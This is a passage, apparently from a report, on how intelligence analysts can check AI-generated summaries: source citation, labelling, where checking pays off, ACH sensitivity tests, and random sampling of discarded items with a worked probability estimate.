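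According to McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, an AI tool would have to cite the original documents, mark exact quotations, and keep facts separate from descriptions of them to meet the third and fourth. For example, a surveillance team might report that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that he "drove evasively" replaces these facts with an interpretation. The tool should list the facts first, then state that they may indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance and cite a source for that view. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

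These requirements address evidence errors and frame errors. In 2024 the directive did not explicitly cover the role of technology in analysis. McMahon wanted it updated to make clear that the human analyst remains responsible for the assessment.

The requirements are not evidence that a tool can meet them or that analysts catch more errors when it does. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit asks how anyone could verify that AI summaries comply. It notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may invent its sources. A single test of a tool is therefore weak evidence that its next summary will comply.

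There is only indirect evidence that labels on AI-written text help. The senior officials in the British exercise knew which items came from AI, while those who approved the Birmingham police report did not, but neither case provides a comparison between readers with and without labels.

The label's position probably matters too. If an AI tool supplied three of a report's 80 sentences, a general note about AI use does not show the reader which three to check. Marking each of those sentences would, as long as the marks remain when someone copies the text into the next document. Readers may also come to ignore a label that appears on everything.

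Even a complete record helps only if someone uses it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations for fewer than one answer in ten. An agency could instead assign someone to compare specific claims with their sources before a report is released.

### Where checking is worth the time

Suppose AI summaries of 60 reports save an analyst five minutes each, or five hours in total. If comparing each summary with its original also takes five minutes, checking all 60 takes up the five hours saved. Checking only ten leaves more than four hours, but this works only if the analyst can tell which ten matter.

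ACH may be more useful for questioning AI input than for choosing the answer. In the matrix for the small republic, the analyst can remove one item at a time and see whether a different hypothesis comes out ahead. The coup stays in first place if the analyst removes the oath of loyalty, the cancelled leave or the missing ballot papers, but removing the parade item puts the president's plot first, so the translation of that item is the one to check. The tribe trial gives this use some support, since ACH users were better at identifying useful evidence and far more likely to test how their conclusion depended on their assumptions. No trial has shown that ACH users would find more AI errors. Removing items one by one can also miss two false items that support each other.

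The best-supported way to check a figure, date or quotation on which a conclusion depends is to open the original. Opening sources is less reliable for catching a wrong interpretation, as the space capsule study showed. For key judgments, having analysts write down their own view before they see the tool's makes more sense, although it also leads them to reject some correct advice. Buçinca and colleagues recommend forcing reflection only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, and considering the AI's uncertainty when choosing those cases.

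Left-out evidence needs a different check, because there is no sentence to compare with a source. An analyst can read a random sample of what the tool discarded. If a share *r* of the discarded items is relevant, the chance that a sample of *n* items contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

When one discarded item in 20 is relevant, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. When only one in 100 is relevant, the chance falls to 45%, and the analyst would have to read about 300 items to reach 95%. At 20 seconds each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is too long for every report but feasible as a monthly test of a filter a whole office uses. The test would still miss documents the tool never collected.
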